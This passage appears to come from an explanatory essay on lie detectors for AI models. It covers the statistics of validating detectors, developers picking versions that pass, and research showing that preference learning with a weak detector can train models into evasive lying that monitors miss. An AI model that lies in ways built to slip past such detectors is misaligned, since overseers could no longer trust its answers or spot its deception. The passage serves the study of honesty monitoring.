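These calculations use error rates for individual replies as error rates for whole models. This favors the detector, because no one has a large, representative collection of deceptive models on which to measure error rates for whole models. Suppose a detector correctly flagged all 13 of the institute's model organisms. Even if they were a random sample of deceptive models, the result would show only that the hit rate is at least 79%, with 95% confidence. Showing a hit rate of at least 95% would take 59 deceptive models with no misses. Thousands of replies from one organism can't replace them, since the detector may fail on the next organism for a reason that affects all its replies. Fulfilling the strong hope of making confident claims about a model's beliefs would require this kind of evidence.

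Repeated testing can make a pass even weaker evidence of honesty. If a developer tests five deceptive versions of a model, and each has an independent 32% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 85% of the time. A developer who changes the model after every alarm and releases the first version to pass may have selected one whose lies the detector misses. An outside evaluator should ask how many versions the developer tested, and use a detector that the developer didn't use to choose between them.

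Training can carry out this selection on a much larger scale, a danger that Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave examined in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). In preference learning, a model learns to give the kinds of answers that reviewers prefer, and reviewers may prefer a pleasing lie if they don't realise it is false. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector when labelling the answers so that detected lies would lose this advantage.

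When the detector's hit rate was high enough, the models became honest. At a lower hit rate, models that explored many answers of their own during training could learn to keep lying in ways the detector missed. This was less likely when models learned from a fixed set of answers or were kept close to their original behaviour. The experiments don't establish a hit rate that would be safe for every model and training method.

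Simple arithmetic explains why the hit rate matters. Suppose an undetected lie earns g more reward than an honest answer, and a detected lie earns p less. If reviewers recognise false alarms and don't penalise them, honesty earns more on average when

H × p > (1 − H) × g

or when H is above g ÷ (g + p). With equal gains and losses, the break-even hit rate is 50%. If an undetected lie gains four times as much as a detected one loses, it is 80%. False alarms then cost review time but don't directly punish honesty. If the software instead deducts a fixed penalty P for every alarm without review, honesty earns more only when (H − F) × P is greater than g.

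An average hit rate above the break-even point can still be too low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of a model's ordinary lies but only 20% of its evasive answers, which make up 10% of its lies. The average hit rate is 83%. If an undetected lie gains one point compared with honesty and a detected lie loses one, an ordinary lie loses 0.8 points on average, but an evasive one gains 0.6. Training that rewards whatever scores best can therefore reduce ordinary lies and increase evasive ones. A method that tries many different answers is more likely to find the evasive kind.

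Training a model differs most from deterring employees in that the rewards depend on which lies the detector actually catches, whereas an exaggerated belief in the polygraph may be enough to keep an employee honest. The hit rate can also fall as training changes the lies. In the example, it would drop from 83% to 20% if only evasive lies remained, and the falling number of alarms would look like growing honesty. To find out whether the model was lying less or the detector was missing more lies, the developer would have to label a new sample of the trained model's answers, including unflagged ones, without using the detector.
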